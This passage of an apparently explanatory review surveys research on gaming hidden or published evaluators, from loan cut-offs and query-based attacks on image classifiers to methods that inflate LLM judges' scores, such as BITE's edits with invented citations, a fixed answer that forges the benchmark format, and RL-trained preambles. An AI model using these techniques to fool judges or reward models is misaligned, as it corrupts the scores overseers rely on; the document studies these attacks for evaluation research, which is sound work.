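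In these comparisons, the institution designed the hidden rule for informed applicants. If the bank in the example knew that everyone would guess 690, it could move its cut-off to 690. Its only errors would then be loans to bad applicants between 590 and 600, who can just reach 690. Ghalme and colleagues prove that an institution can learn a good rule in the usual way if it knows how applicants will respond. They also point out that the price of opacity can be negative, and that a hidden rule designed without gaming in mind can beat the best published one.

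An earlier paper, *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016), measures the reverse, dividing the designer's cost with a published algorithm by the cost with a hidden one. It assumes that users can be strategic only if the algorithm is published. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people still try to game a hidden algorithm, using whatever they can find out about it. Much of the disagreement about secrecy is over which assumption fits a given system.

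### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested secrecy on real people. They recruited 1,557 Kenyans to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made. In some weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants either a standard rule for making this guess or one designed to withstand manipulation, and either showed them the rule or kept it hidden. To design the second rule, they had paid people in other weeks to change particular habits and measured how much those habits changed. Text messages were easy to manipulate, so the second rule gave them less weight.

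The typical prediction errors, averaged over three target characteristics, were:

| | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a published robust one raised error by only 8%. Björkegren and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how much error transparency adds, since people might eventually work out a hidden rule anyway. But the robust rule also did better when hidden, the opposite of the result in the Prosper simulations.

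One likely reason is that the Kenyan rule paid people in proportion to a score, with no cut-off, so nobody had to change their behaviour to avoid being refused. Participants also had little chance to learn a hidden rule. People who were told only to act like a high earner made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the reverse of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were smaller than their standard errors. The differences between figures in the table are also uncertain, because each figure comes from only 216 to 252 person-weeks.

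### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can also publish partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), applicants start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use, and the institution can truthfully tell them that some of the possible rules are not in use.

One of their examples, scaled up by 100, has an unqualified applicant with a score of 0 and a qualified one with a score of 40. An applicant gains 100 by passing and loses 1 for each point they add to their score. The true cut-off is 50, but the applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70.

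- If the institution publishes the cut-off, the unqualified applicant pays 50 to gain 100, and passes.
- If it says nothing, the unqualified applicant goes all the way to 70 to be sure, and passes.
- If it says only that the cut-off is not 70, the chance of a cut-off of 10 rises to two-thirds. Stopping at 10 now looks like the better bargain (an expected gain of 57, against 50 for going to 50), so the unqualified applicant stops there and fails.

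The qualified applicant passes in all three cases. Partial disclosure is best here only because the applicants' beliefs are wrong in a way that helps the institution, and the institution has to know those beliefs. With arbitrary beliefs, finding the best announcement is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Cohen and colleagues have a more general result for rules that apply a cut-off to a single score. Whatever applicants believe, revealing nothing about the rule never lets through more unqualified people than publishing it, but publishing it always keeps wrongful refusals to a minimum.

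*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies cautious applicants who make a change only if it would satisfy every rule the institution might be using. In one example, a firm says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. Strong candidates already know both, while someone who knows only one has to study the other to be sure of passing. In an artificial test, accuracy was 88.4% when the institution disclosed a single rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. A longer list is not always better, because it also discourages qualified people.

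Hikri and Rosenfeld also ran simulations with American employment records. When they trained a rule for full disclosure and then made it vague, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing. When they trained the rule and the vagueness together, accuracy rose and then levelled off. This supports the view that the price of opacity comes from a mismatch between the applicants a designer planned for and those who actually applied.

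### Applicants who remember old rules

Institutions often update their rules, and people may know last year's better than this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of all the earlier rules. Each round further back multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a rule from ten rounds ago counts about 39% as much as the previous round's rule.

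Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. This happens because qualified applicants keep trying to meet the old rule after the institution corrects it, and the institution rejects them until their memory of the old rule fades.

In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different sets of true features that people can disguise as the same set. If applicants know the rule and cannot meet it, they have no reason to change their features, so the institution sees the true ones and can learn from its mistake. Applicants who have to guess the rule may change their features and still fail, in which case the institution sees only the altered features and learns less. These results cover worst cases for algorithms that make no random choices, so they do not show how much secrecy harms the institution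 on average.

### Spam filters, judges and reward models

In these models, secrecy mostly harms deserving people who have to change something to pass and cannot tell what. That describes loan applicants better than people who send email. Ordinary senders do not study the spam filter, and a good filter delivers their messages anyway. If only spammers adapt, E contains only spammers, and hiding the filter can reduce errors but not add to them. Cohen and colleagues' result about unqualified applicants supports the same conclusion. Secrecy is therefore useful against an attacker who only wants to pass, as long as the evaluator stays hidden.

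LLM judges are a mixed case. Someone submitting an honest answer may need to know that the judge expects full working, not just a result. If the operator hides this, good answers fail because the people submitting them didn't know the requirement. But knowing that the judge favours long answers is useful mainly for gaming. The theory therefore gives some support to publishing what counts as a good answer while keeping the judge's weights and known biases private.

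The models also depend on gaming requiring substantial money or effort. The 700 cut-off works because every point costs £10. If points were free, everyone would reach any cut-off the bank chose, so raising it would achieve nothing. Rewriting an answer with a language model takes almost no effort, so the attacker's main work is finding out which changes succeed. Secrecy adds to that work, though by less if attacks built on other models also succeed against the hidden evaluator. An attacker who is unsure of the cut-off can also aim well above it, which the loan applicants could not always afford to do.

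A policy in training fits the theory worst. It has no costs to weigh, and it does not need to guess the rule because it gets a reward for every answer. Shao and colleagues briefly discuss applicants who use a learning algorithm, and note that the institution can keep making mistakes indefinitely if such applicants always have some chance of choosing a worse option, but they do not have a full theory of this case. Hiding a reward model's weights from the policy makes no difference, since the training update never uses them, and the rewards cannot be hidden because the policy needs them to learn.

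## Experiments with repeated queries

An attacker who can query a hidden evaluator can improve an input by trial and error. Researchers first measured how well this works on image classifiers, where the attacker alters a picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. They have since run similar searches against LLM judges, editing text instead of pixels.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

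Without the weights, the obvious way to find out how each pixel affects the classifier's output is to change one pixel at a time and watch the score, but a photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and early attacks of this kind took millions of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once with random noise. Their estimate comes from a method called natural evolution strategies:

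gradient ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ).

Here x is the image, each δᵢ is one of n random noise patterns, σ sets the strength of the noise, and F is the probability the classifier gives to the label the attacker wants. The attacker tries each pattern twice, once added to the image and once subtracted from it. If adding it gives a probability of 0.023 and subtracting it gives 0.018, the pair contributes the pattern multiplied by 0.005. With enough pairs, the sum points roughly in the direction that raises the probability. The attacker changes the image by a small step in that direction and starts again.

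Ilyas and colleagues used repeated queries to attack a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, the attacker had to make the network return a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. When the attacker saw every probability, 99.2% of attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, 93.6% succeeded, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the attacker saw only labels, 90% succeeded, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Without scores, the attacker had to create a substitute score by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the network returned the wanted label.

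Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, then charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker could see all the probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker could see only labels.

### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) had already shown that an attacker could fool a classifier by seeing only its labels. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original photograph, such as pure noise, and gradually moves it towards the photograph. Each step is a random move that keeps the image at the same distance from the photograph, followed by a small move closer. The attack keeps the step only if the label still differs from the photograph's. It also adjusts the size of the random moves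 so that about half of them succeed, which makes each label as informative as possible.

The attack by Brendel and colleagues produced images about as close to the originals as those from attacks that used the weights. On one ImageNet network, though, it took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, while a strong gradient-based attack took 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. An attacker who only needs the change to be hard to see can stop much earlier. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities, on a handful of pictures. These models were harder to fool, and most of the perturbations were much larger than those on ImageNet.

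The Boundary Attack learns nothing from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both outcomes:

direction ≈ (1 / B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where each u_b is one of B random directions, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. This is nearly the same sum as before, with the label in place of the probability. It works only close to the boundary, since elsewhere φ is the same in every direction, so the attack returns to the boundary by binary search after each step. In one comparison it succeeded on about 70% of images within 1,000 queries, a rate the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000. Forcing a particular wrong label remained much harder. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median change was 13 times as large as when any wrong label would do.

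*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary precisely. It tries both at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that one is better.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) fools image classifiers without using gradients. It covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, keeping the change if the classifier's scores move towards a misclassification. The squares shrink over time. Against three ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images, and successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. On one network the median was a single query, so the initial stripes were usually enough without any feedback from the classifier.

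| Attack on ImageNet | Feedback | Goal | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All probabilities | A chosen wrong label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | A chosen wrong label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Label only | A chosen wrong label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | Label only | Any wrong label | 1,000 (limit) | About 50% |
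| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 (average) | 99.7% to 100% |

The number of queries depends on the attacker's goal as much as on the method, so the fall from 11,550 queries to under 200 only partly reflects better methods. Chen and colleagues also allowed slightly larger changes to each pixel. Most spammers only need the label "not spam", which is the only wrong label a two-way classifier can give their messages.

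In their survey of attacks up to 2023, Suya and colleagues found that random search was still the best approach when the attacker has a fixed limit on how much to change, whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. Estimating gradients works better when the aim is the smallest possible change. They also found that some newer attacks had looked better than older ones because the comparisons gave them more access. When they let one older query attack use surrogate models, the results contradicted a published claim that a newer method was better.

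Having the weights does not always make an attack stronger. On one classifier of handwritten digits, a standard gradient attack with 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack, which does not use the weights, cut it to 2.4%. The network's gradients did not reliably point toward inputs it would misclassify. A company that tests its evaluator only with gradient attacks can therefore overestimate the evaluator's robustness, even against outsiders.

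### BITE: searching for edits that please a judge

An attacker cannot add faint noise to an essay, and a judge that marks from 1 to 9 will often give the same mark after a small edit. Yang and colleagues therefore let their attacker choose from eight larger edits. Three change the format by adding Markdown, adding emoji, or turning the answer into structured data. Two make the wording more cheerful or more long-winded. The other three insert an irrelevant fact, an invented book citation, or an invented claim that the answer is popular.

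Their method, BITE, treats the choice among these edits as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide their coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the ones they have hardly tried. "Contextual" means that the best choice may depend on the situation, which here is the question and the current answer. Each round has four steps:

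1. BITE picks one of the three best answers so far at random.
2. It converts the question and answer into a list of numbers, x, and chooses the edit b with the largest value of x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x). The first term is the predicted gain in score. The second is a bonus for edits that it has rarely tried in similar cases.
3. A small language model makes the edit, and the judge scores the result.
4. The change in score updates θ_b and A_b, the running estimates for that edit, and BITE keeps the three best answers.

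After 25 rounds, the average gain was 2.01 for Qwen3-235B, 1.91 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.36 for o3-mini and 1.35 for Llama 3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues describe this as one to two points on a 9-point scale. That may understate the effect, because the published averages seem to include comparisons against a reference answer, which were scored on much shorter scales. For Qwen3-235B, the gains in a separate test were 2.69 points for single answers and 1.42 for comparisons, which average close to 2.01.

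In a test on three small judges, BITE also gained about as much as, or more than, a gradient attack that used the judge's weights. BITE gained 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0 points in 25 rounds, while the gradient attack gained 1.0, 2.0 and 0 points in 600 steps. The gradient attack gained nothing on the third judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because the attack was designed to control the first words of the reply.

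### Where the gains come from

Yang and colleagues ran three simpler attacks for comparison. In the first, a language model rewrote the answer once to make it clearer. The second repeated that rewriting for 25 rounds and kept the best result. The third used BITE's eight edits but chose among them at random. These are the gains for single answers on two chatbot benchmarks, in points on the 9-point scale:

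| Questions | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, factual | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Arena-Hard, factual | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| Average | 1.43 | 1.91 | 2.61 | 2.70 |

More than half of the average gain comes from asking a language model once to make the answer clearer. Learning which edits work adds only 0.09 points over choosing them at random, or about 3% of the total gain. When the judge compares two answers, that learning accounts for more of the gain, 8% to 13%.

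This is unsurprising with so few rounds. BITE can try each edit only about three times, and it has to fit a separate model with hundreds of parameters for each edit. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how much BITE can lose through poor choices, but the limit is of the order of dK√T, where d is the length of x, K the number of edits and T the number of rounds. Their embedding model outputs vectors of length 384, which makes the limit about 15,000 points. On a 9-point scale, BITE can lose at most 200 points in 25 rounds anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. A defender who prevented an attacker from learning would therefore still leave the attacker with nearly all of the gain.

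### Keeping the best of many noisy scores

The figures for BITE, random edits and repeated rewriting all use the best score seen in the whole run, which can inflate them if the judge's scores vary by chance. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 6 90% of the time and a 7 the other 10%. Someone who submits it unchanged 25 times has a 93% chance of getting at least one 7. The average score is 6.1, but the best of 25 scores averages about 6.9, so resubmitting the same answer appears to gain 0.8 points.

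If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 25 scores will be about 2s above the average. Yang and colleagues do not report how much their judges' scores vary for an unchanged answer. In the table above, repeated rewriting beats a single rewrite by 0.48 points on average, and an s of a quarter of a point would be enough to explain that. The gain from a single rewrite doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't come from picking the best of several scores. Noise is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between random edits and repeated rewriting, since both attacks had 25 chances.

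A researcher could measure the lasting gain by scoring the winning answer and the original again several times and comparing the averages. A lucky score still helps the attacker if a leaderboard records each contestant's best score, but not if the operator rescores the final submission, because only the effect of the edits carries over to the new score.

### The paper-review test

Yang and colleagues also tried BITE on a benchmark for automated reviewing of research papers. The scores were:

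| Judge | Before | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |

For DeepSeek-R1, repeated rewriting accounts for 1.17 of the 1.96 points, the wider choice of edits for another 0.47, and learning for 0.32. Three of the five judges' scores changed by less than half a point in total.

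It is unclear what these scores measure. Yang and colleagues present the test as a warning that authors could inflate the marks of their own papers, but their appendix describes editing a review that a language model had already written, not the paper. A judge that can be swayed by a polished review has a real weakness, but a different one, since authors normally cannot edit their reviews.

### Is a better style gaming?

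Whether a style edit counts as gaming depends on what the judge's score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure helpfulness, rewriting an answer more clearly is a legitimate improvement, and the first 1.43 points of BITE's average gain may be partly deserved. But if a judge meant to assess only correctness gives the rewrite a higher score, the judge is flawed, even though readers would appreciate the clearer answer.

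Among the eight edits, headings can make a long answer easier to use, but padding and irrelevant facts make it worse for most readers. The invented citation and the invented popularity add false claims, and a judge that rewards them is making a mistake on any reasonable view of its job. They also don't fit well with the description of BITE as an attack that preserves meaning. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well each edit preserved the original meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, padding got 1.00 and the invented citation 0.72. The published gains cover all eight edits together, so they don't show how many points came from the false claims.

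The best evidence of gaming is that BITE gained more on factual questions, where style should matter less, than on open-ended ones. But Yang and colleagues did not ask people which version of an answer they preferred, so we cannot tell how much of the gain is gaming and how much is better writing.

### Starting from bad answers

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by starting from deliberately poor answers. A weak model wrote low-quality answers to tasks such as translation and summarisation, and people checked that the faults were there. The paper's testing framework, RobustJudge, then applies 15 attacks and records whether the judge raises the bad answer's score or prefers it to a good reference answer.

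For single answers, RobustJudge subtracts any real change in quality, as measured by a separate automatic metric:

adjusted gain = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in the quality metric).

If the judge's score rises from 3 to 7 and the metric from 0.5 to 0.6, the adjusted gain is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the adjusted gain is above zero. This is a low bar, because the adjusted gain is also positive when the inserted text makes the answer worse and the judge's score stays the same.

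The most effective attack on translation inserted a fixed passage that combined several known tricks for misleading language models, and it used no feedback from the judge. It succeeded in 95% of cases when judges evaluated single answers. When judges compared translations, they failed to choose the better one 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Attacks that searched for better wording using the judge's responses were less effective in comparisons, and attacks optimised on another model's weights did worse still. All the searches had fixed budgets, so longer ones might have done better.

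The failure rate in comparisons varied widely by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, it was between 62% and 74% for summarising text and for summarising or generating code, but about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. These rates include mistakes the judges would have made without an attack. Li and colleagues suggest that a judge can check a mathematical answer against clear constraints, whereas fluency and relevance are easier to fake.

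### Judges and prompt templates

No type of judge was reliably robust. Over seven attacks, the average success rate was about 76% against both models trained specifically for judging and general-purpose models. Frequent success did not always mean large gains. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time, but the average adjusted gain was equivalent to only 1.2 points out of 10. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 92% and 2.6 points. Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested only judges from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

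The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed in 38% of comparisons with a plain template and in 96% with a more detailed one from the Arena-Hard benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard template cut failures from 7% to zero, while a template from Google raised them to 73%. An operator therefore cannot pick a robust template based on results from a different model.

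Li and colleagues tried to improve Arena-Hard's template by changing one component at a time, such as the list of criteria or the instruction to explain the verdict. They tested the changes with one attack, one language pair and one judge, OpenChat-3.5. The new template cut Mistral-7B's failures under that attack from 96% to 14%. They report that it consistently outperforms existing templates, but in their own results OpenChat-3.5's average failure rate over three attacks was higher with the new template (6.1%) than with Arena-Hard's (2.1%).

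### A commercial judging service

Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a service from Alibaba Cloud, and its more advanced version, PAI-Judge Plus. Both score an answer out of 10 on five qualities, such as accuracy and fluency, and give an overall score. The researchers did not know which models or instructions the services used.

Li and colleagues tested their attacks on one flawed answer, and most of the attacks that need no feedback had little effect. They then had a language model rewrite the answer repeatedly, using the returned scores as a guide and keeping the original errors, but this did not produce a stable increase either. The scores changed a great deal only when they added long stretches of irrelevant text, and the changes went in both directions. As the text grew, PAI-Judge's overall score varied between about 4 and 8. PAI-Judge Plus gave an overall score of about 8 at one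 length and about 1 at two others.

A service is unreliable if it scores the same flawed answer anywhere from 1 to 8 depending on the padding, but we can't tell from one answer how common the problem is or whether the high scores would recur. An attacker who tried many padding lengths and submitted the highest-scoring version would again be selecting on a noisy score, and would benefit only if the service gave that version the same score the next time.

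## Experiments with attacks carried over from other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker practises on a surrogate model and so avoids the trail of failed attempts that searching by querying the target would leave. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often an attack on one LLM judge also works on another.

### Why an attack carries over

Suppose an attacker has the weights of a surrogate f and wants a higher score from a target g. The attacker moves the input x a small distance ε in the direction that raises f fastest. The target's score then changes by roughly

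ε · ‖∇g(x)‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇g(x)‖ is how steeply the target's score can change at x, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients line up exactly, cos θ is 1 and the attacker does as well as someone with the target's weights. If cos θ is 0.1, the attack has a tenth of the effect. That is still far better than chance. A 300-by-300 colour photograph consists of 270,000 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large is typically about 0.002.

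If an attack on one model also works on another, the models must have something in common. They may have learned the same chance patterns from shared training data. For example, if a public collection of email happens to contain many legitimate messages from one company, every spam filter trained on it may learn to treat that company's signature as a sign of legitimate mail. The models may also rely on the same features because those features are useful. Clear headings often accompany careful answers, so judges from unrelated companies can each learn to reward headings. Or one model may have learned from another's outputs, in which case it probably copied some of the mistakes. Developers often train on text from stronger models without saying which, so outsiders can't always tell which judges are related.

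An early paper on transfer, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), distinguished transfer between two models of the same type, such as two neural networks, from transfer between different types, such as a logistic regression and a neural network (as described in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023). Later researchers argued that simple surrogates work best because their gradients align better with the target's, and that simple targets resist best because their gradients are small. Gradient alignment and gradient size are the two factors in the formula above.

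### When the surrogate does not match the target

When Alecci and colleagues tried to test large technology companies' models, they didn't know what data to train a surrogate on. Most earlier experiments had avoided this problem by giving attacker and target the same data. Their DUMB study instead varies the **d**ataset so**u**rce, the **m**odel architecture, and the **b**alance between classes in the training data. Each can match or differ between attacker and target, which gives eight scenarios.

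| Scenario | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Targets per surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 1 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 3 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 2 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 6 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 1 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 3 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 2 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 6 |

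The researchers collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they trained 24 classifiers, covering every combination of two image sources, four class balances (from 50/50 to 20/80) and three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG). Each classifier served as the surrogate against all 24 classifiers for that task, including itself. The C1 row measures a white-box attack, because the surrogate there is the target itself. With seven attacks, this gave 12,096 tests of 300 images each. They also tried six simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring.

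Architecture mattered most. All seven attacks did better when the attacker's model and the target had the same architecture, and nearly failed otherwise. The strongest attack had been designed for transfer. On the men/women task, it fooled the target almost every time in four of the eight scenarios. Attacks on the bicycle task transferred poorly. Alecci and colleagues suggest this is because more accurate classifiers are harder to fool. The bicycle classifiers had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.95 for men and women. With only three tasks, though, something else about the photographs could explain the difference.

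The simple edits beat the computed attacks in 24% of comparisons on two of the tasks and 30% on the third, mostly when the architectures differed. The most effective edit covered part of the picture with a black square, which is easy to notice.

Class balance affected which mistakes were easy to cause. If a classifier had been trained on one cat for every four dogs, an attacker could easily get it to label a cat as a dog but had great difficulty doing the reverse. This is a problem for filters trained on few abusive messages and many harmless ones, because attackers want abusive messages labeled as harmless, which is the easier mistake to cause.

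The evidence about data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues conclude that the source matters, but their statistical test compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction, rather than matching sources with different ones. They also report the significant difference for cats and dogs, the task on which they describe the two distributions as nearly overlapping. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which applies the scheme to five detectors of faked faces, offers some indirect support. Training the detectors on examples of attacks protected them less when the attacker's dataset differed from the defender's, and sometimes seemed to make them more vulnerable.

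Experiments on whether attacks transfer between LLM judges have had mixed results, even though most language models are variants of a single architecture, the transformer.

### One fixed answer to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack can carry over to questions the attacker has never seen. They built a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question, and entered it in three benchmarks that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with a reference answer, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. The text answers none of the questions, so the test avoids the dispute over whether better style deserves a better score.

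Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The researchers then wrote a text that imitates the format in which the benchmark presents answers, so that the judge mistakes the forged contents for the real question and answers. In another version, they added an opening string found by a random search that kept changes making the judge more likely to choose the null model.

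| Benchmark | Best verified real model, October 2024 | Handwritten text | With random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval corrects for length so that long answers don't win unfairly. The null model's text was short, so the correction added almost ten points to its win rate.

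The attack needed the evaluation form, which was public, and some ordinary questions, which came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. It did not need the judge's weights or the benchmark's questions. The search also had to query the judge repeatedly, and it used the probability of each verdict, which many interfaces don't return. For AlpacaEval, it ran for 384 steps on ten questions, which is 3,840 queries at one query per question per step, or twice as many if each step tried both orders of the answers. The MT-Bench search needed only about 256 queries.

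Hiding the questions gave little protection because the form is the same for all of them. When Zheng and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the judge, an answer found by searching on public questions had a length-corrected win rate of 95.4%, compared with 99.8% for one found using the real test questions. Hiding the exact wording of the form did not help much either. An answer found using four paraphrases of the form still had a 92.1% win rate on the official version.

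The handwritten text had a 76.8% win rate with GPT-4 as the judge, but 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. A new search on each Llama judge raised both rates to about 95%, so these judges were exploitable too, but the attacker had to query them to find text that worked.

### A small model that writes instructions

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attack that carries over to new judges much better. A small "preamble generator" reads a question and writes instructions on how to answer it. A second model follows those instructions, and the judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the instructions. Training changes only the generator's weights and requires nothing from the judge except its scores.

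For each training question q, the generator writes two preambles, p and p′, which lead to answers c and c′ with scores R(q, c) and R(q, c′). Training reduces the loss

[ R(q, c) − R(q, c′) − β · ( ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π₀(p′)) ) ]²,

where π(p) is the generator's current probability of writing p and π₀(p) is its probability before training. The loss is zero when the generator has shifted towards the better preamble in proportion to its lead. β controls how far it may drift. In this study β was 0.03, so a lead of one point calls for multiplying the odds of p over p′ by about e³³, which is hardly any restraint. One of the generators, based on Llama, drifted into repetitive and partly unreadable instructions that still raised scores.

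The researchers trained the preamble generators on UltraFeedback questions and tested them on MT-Bench. With Command R+ as the judge, as in training, the preambles raised Command R7B's average score from 7.29 to 7.93, Command R's from 7.83 to 8.18, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 8.06 to 8.22.

Expert raters who didn't know which answers came from the attack saw almost no improvement, giving Command R7B an average of 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them. Accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions, averaged over the models, fell from 45.9% to 44.2%, even though the judge's scores rose most on these questions. The answers produced with the attack had clearer headings and paragraphs, and Alazraki and colleagues suggest that layout alone may explain the higher scores. These results are cleaner evidence of gaming than the BITE results, which didn't include human ratings.

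They then had three other judges score Command R7B's answers. The table shows how much each attack changed the average score. The other attacks alter a finished answer, and three of them resemble edits in BITE's set.

| Attack | Command R+ (used in training) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | +0.02 | −0.22 | −0.79 | −0.28 |
| Invented popularity | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
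| Invented citation | +0.11 | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| Visible "refinement" of the answer | +0.32 | +0.13 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Fixed phrase from earlier research | +0.12 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Trained preambles | +0.64 | +0.49 | +0.31 | +0.42 |

The preambles kept between about half and three-quarters of their gain on judges that were new to the generator. Most of the other attacks lowered scores instead of raising them. Al Masoud and colleagues cite research in which short phrases found on small surrogates reliably raised the scores that larger judges gave, but in their own experiments one such phrase lowered the scores from all three new judges. However, its inventors had found it on a different dataset, and repeating their exhaustive search on the new training questions would have taken about four billion calls to the judge.

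The preambles also worked when the researchers changed the answering model. The Command R+ score rose by 0.11 to 0.39 points in all six combinations of a generator with an answering model it had not trained with, though the smaller gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the preambles added 3.5 points out of 100 with Command R+ as the judge but only 1.2 with GPT-4.

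An ablation by Alazraki and colleagues helps to explain why so much carried over. When they hid the question from the generator, so that it had to write general instructions, it kept 73% to 89% of its gain with Command R+. Most of what it had learned was apparently a way of answering that this judge scored highly, whatever the question.

### Edits that mostly failed on other judges

Yang and colleagues got a much less encouraging result for attackers. They took the final answers from successful BITE attacks on one judge and gave them to each of the other four. An attack counted as transferred if the second judge also scored the edited answer higher than the original. Success rates between different judges were low and asymmetric. Answers tuned on Qwen3-235B often worked on other judges. Transferred answers seldom worked on Qwen3-235B itself and worked best on DeepSeek-R1.

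They explain the transfer by suggesting that other developers may train on Qwen3-235B's outputs, which could pass its preferences on to those developers' models. This is a guess based on the pattern of transfer, and the study has no training records to check it against.

A regression on the edited answers estimated how each judge's scores varied with stylistic features. All five judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with italics. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also tended to score answers with special characters higher, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to score them lower. An answer tuned on one judge can therefore contain some changes that raise its score with another judge and some that lower it.

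Other studies also found uneven transfer:

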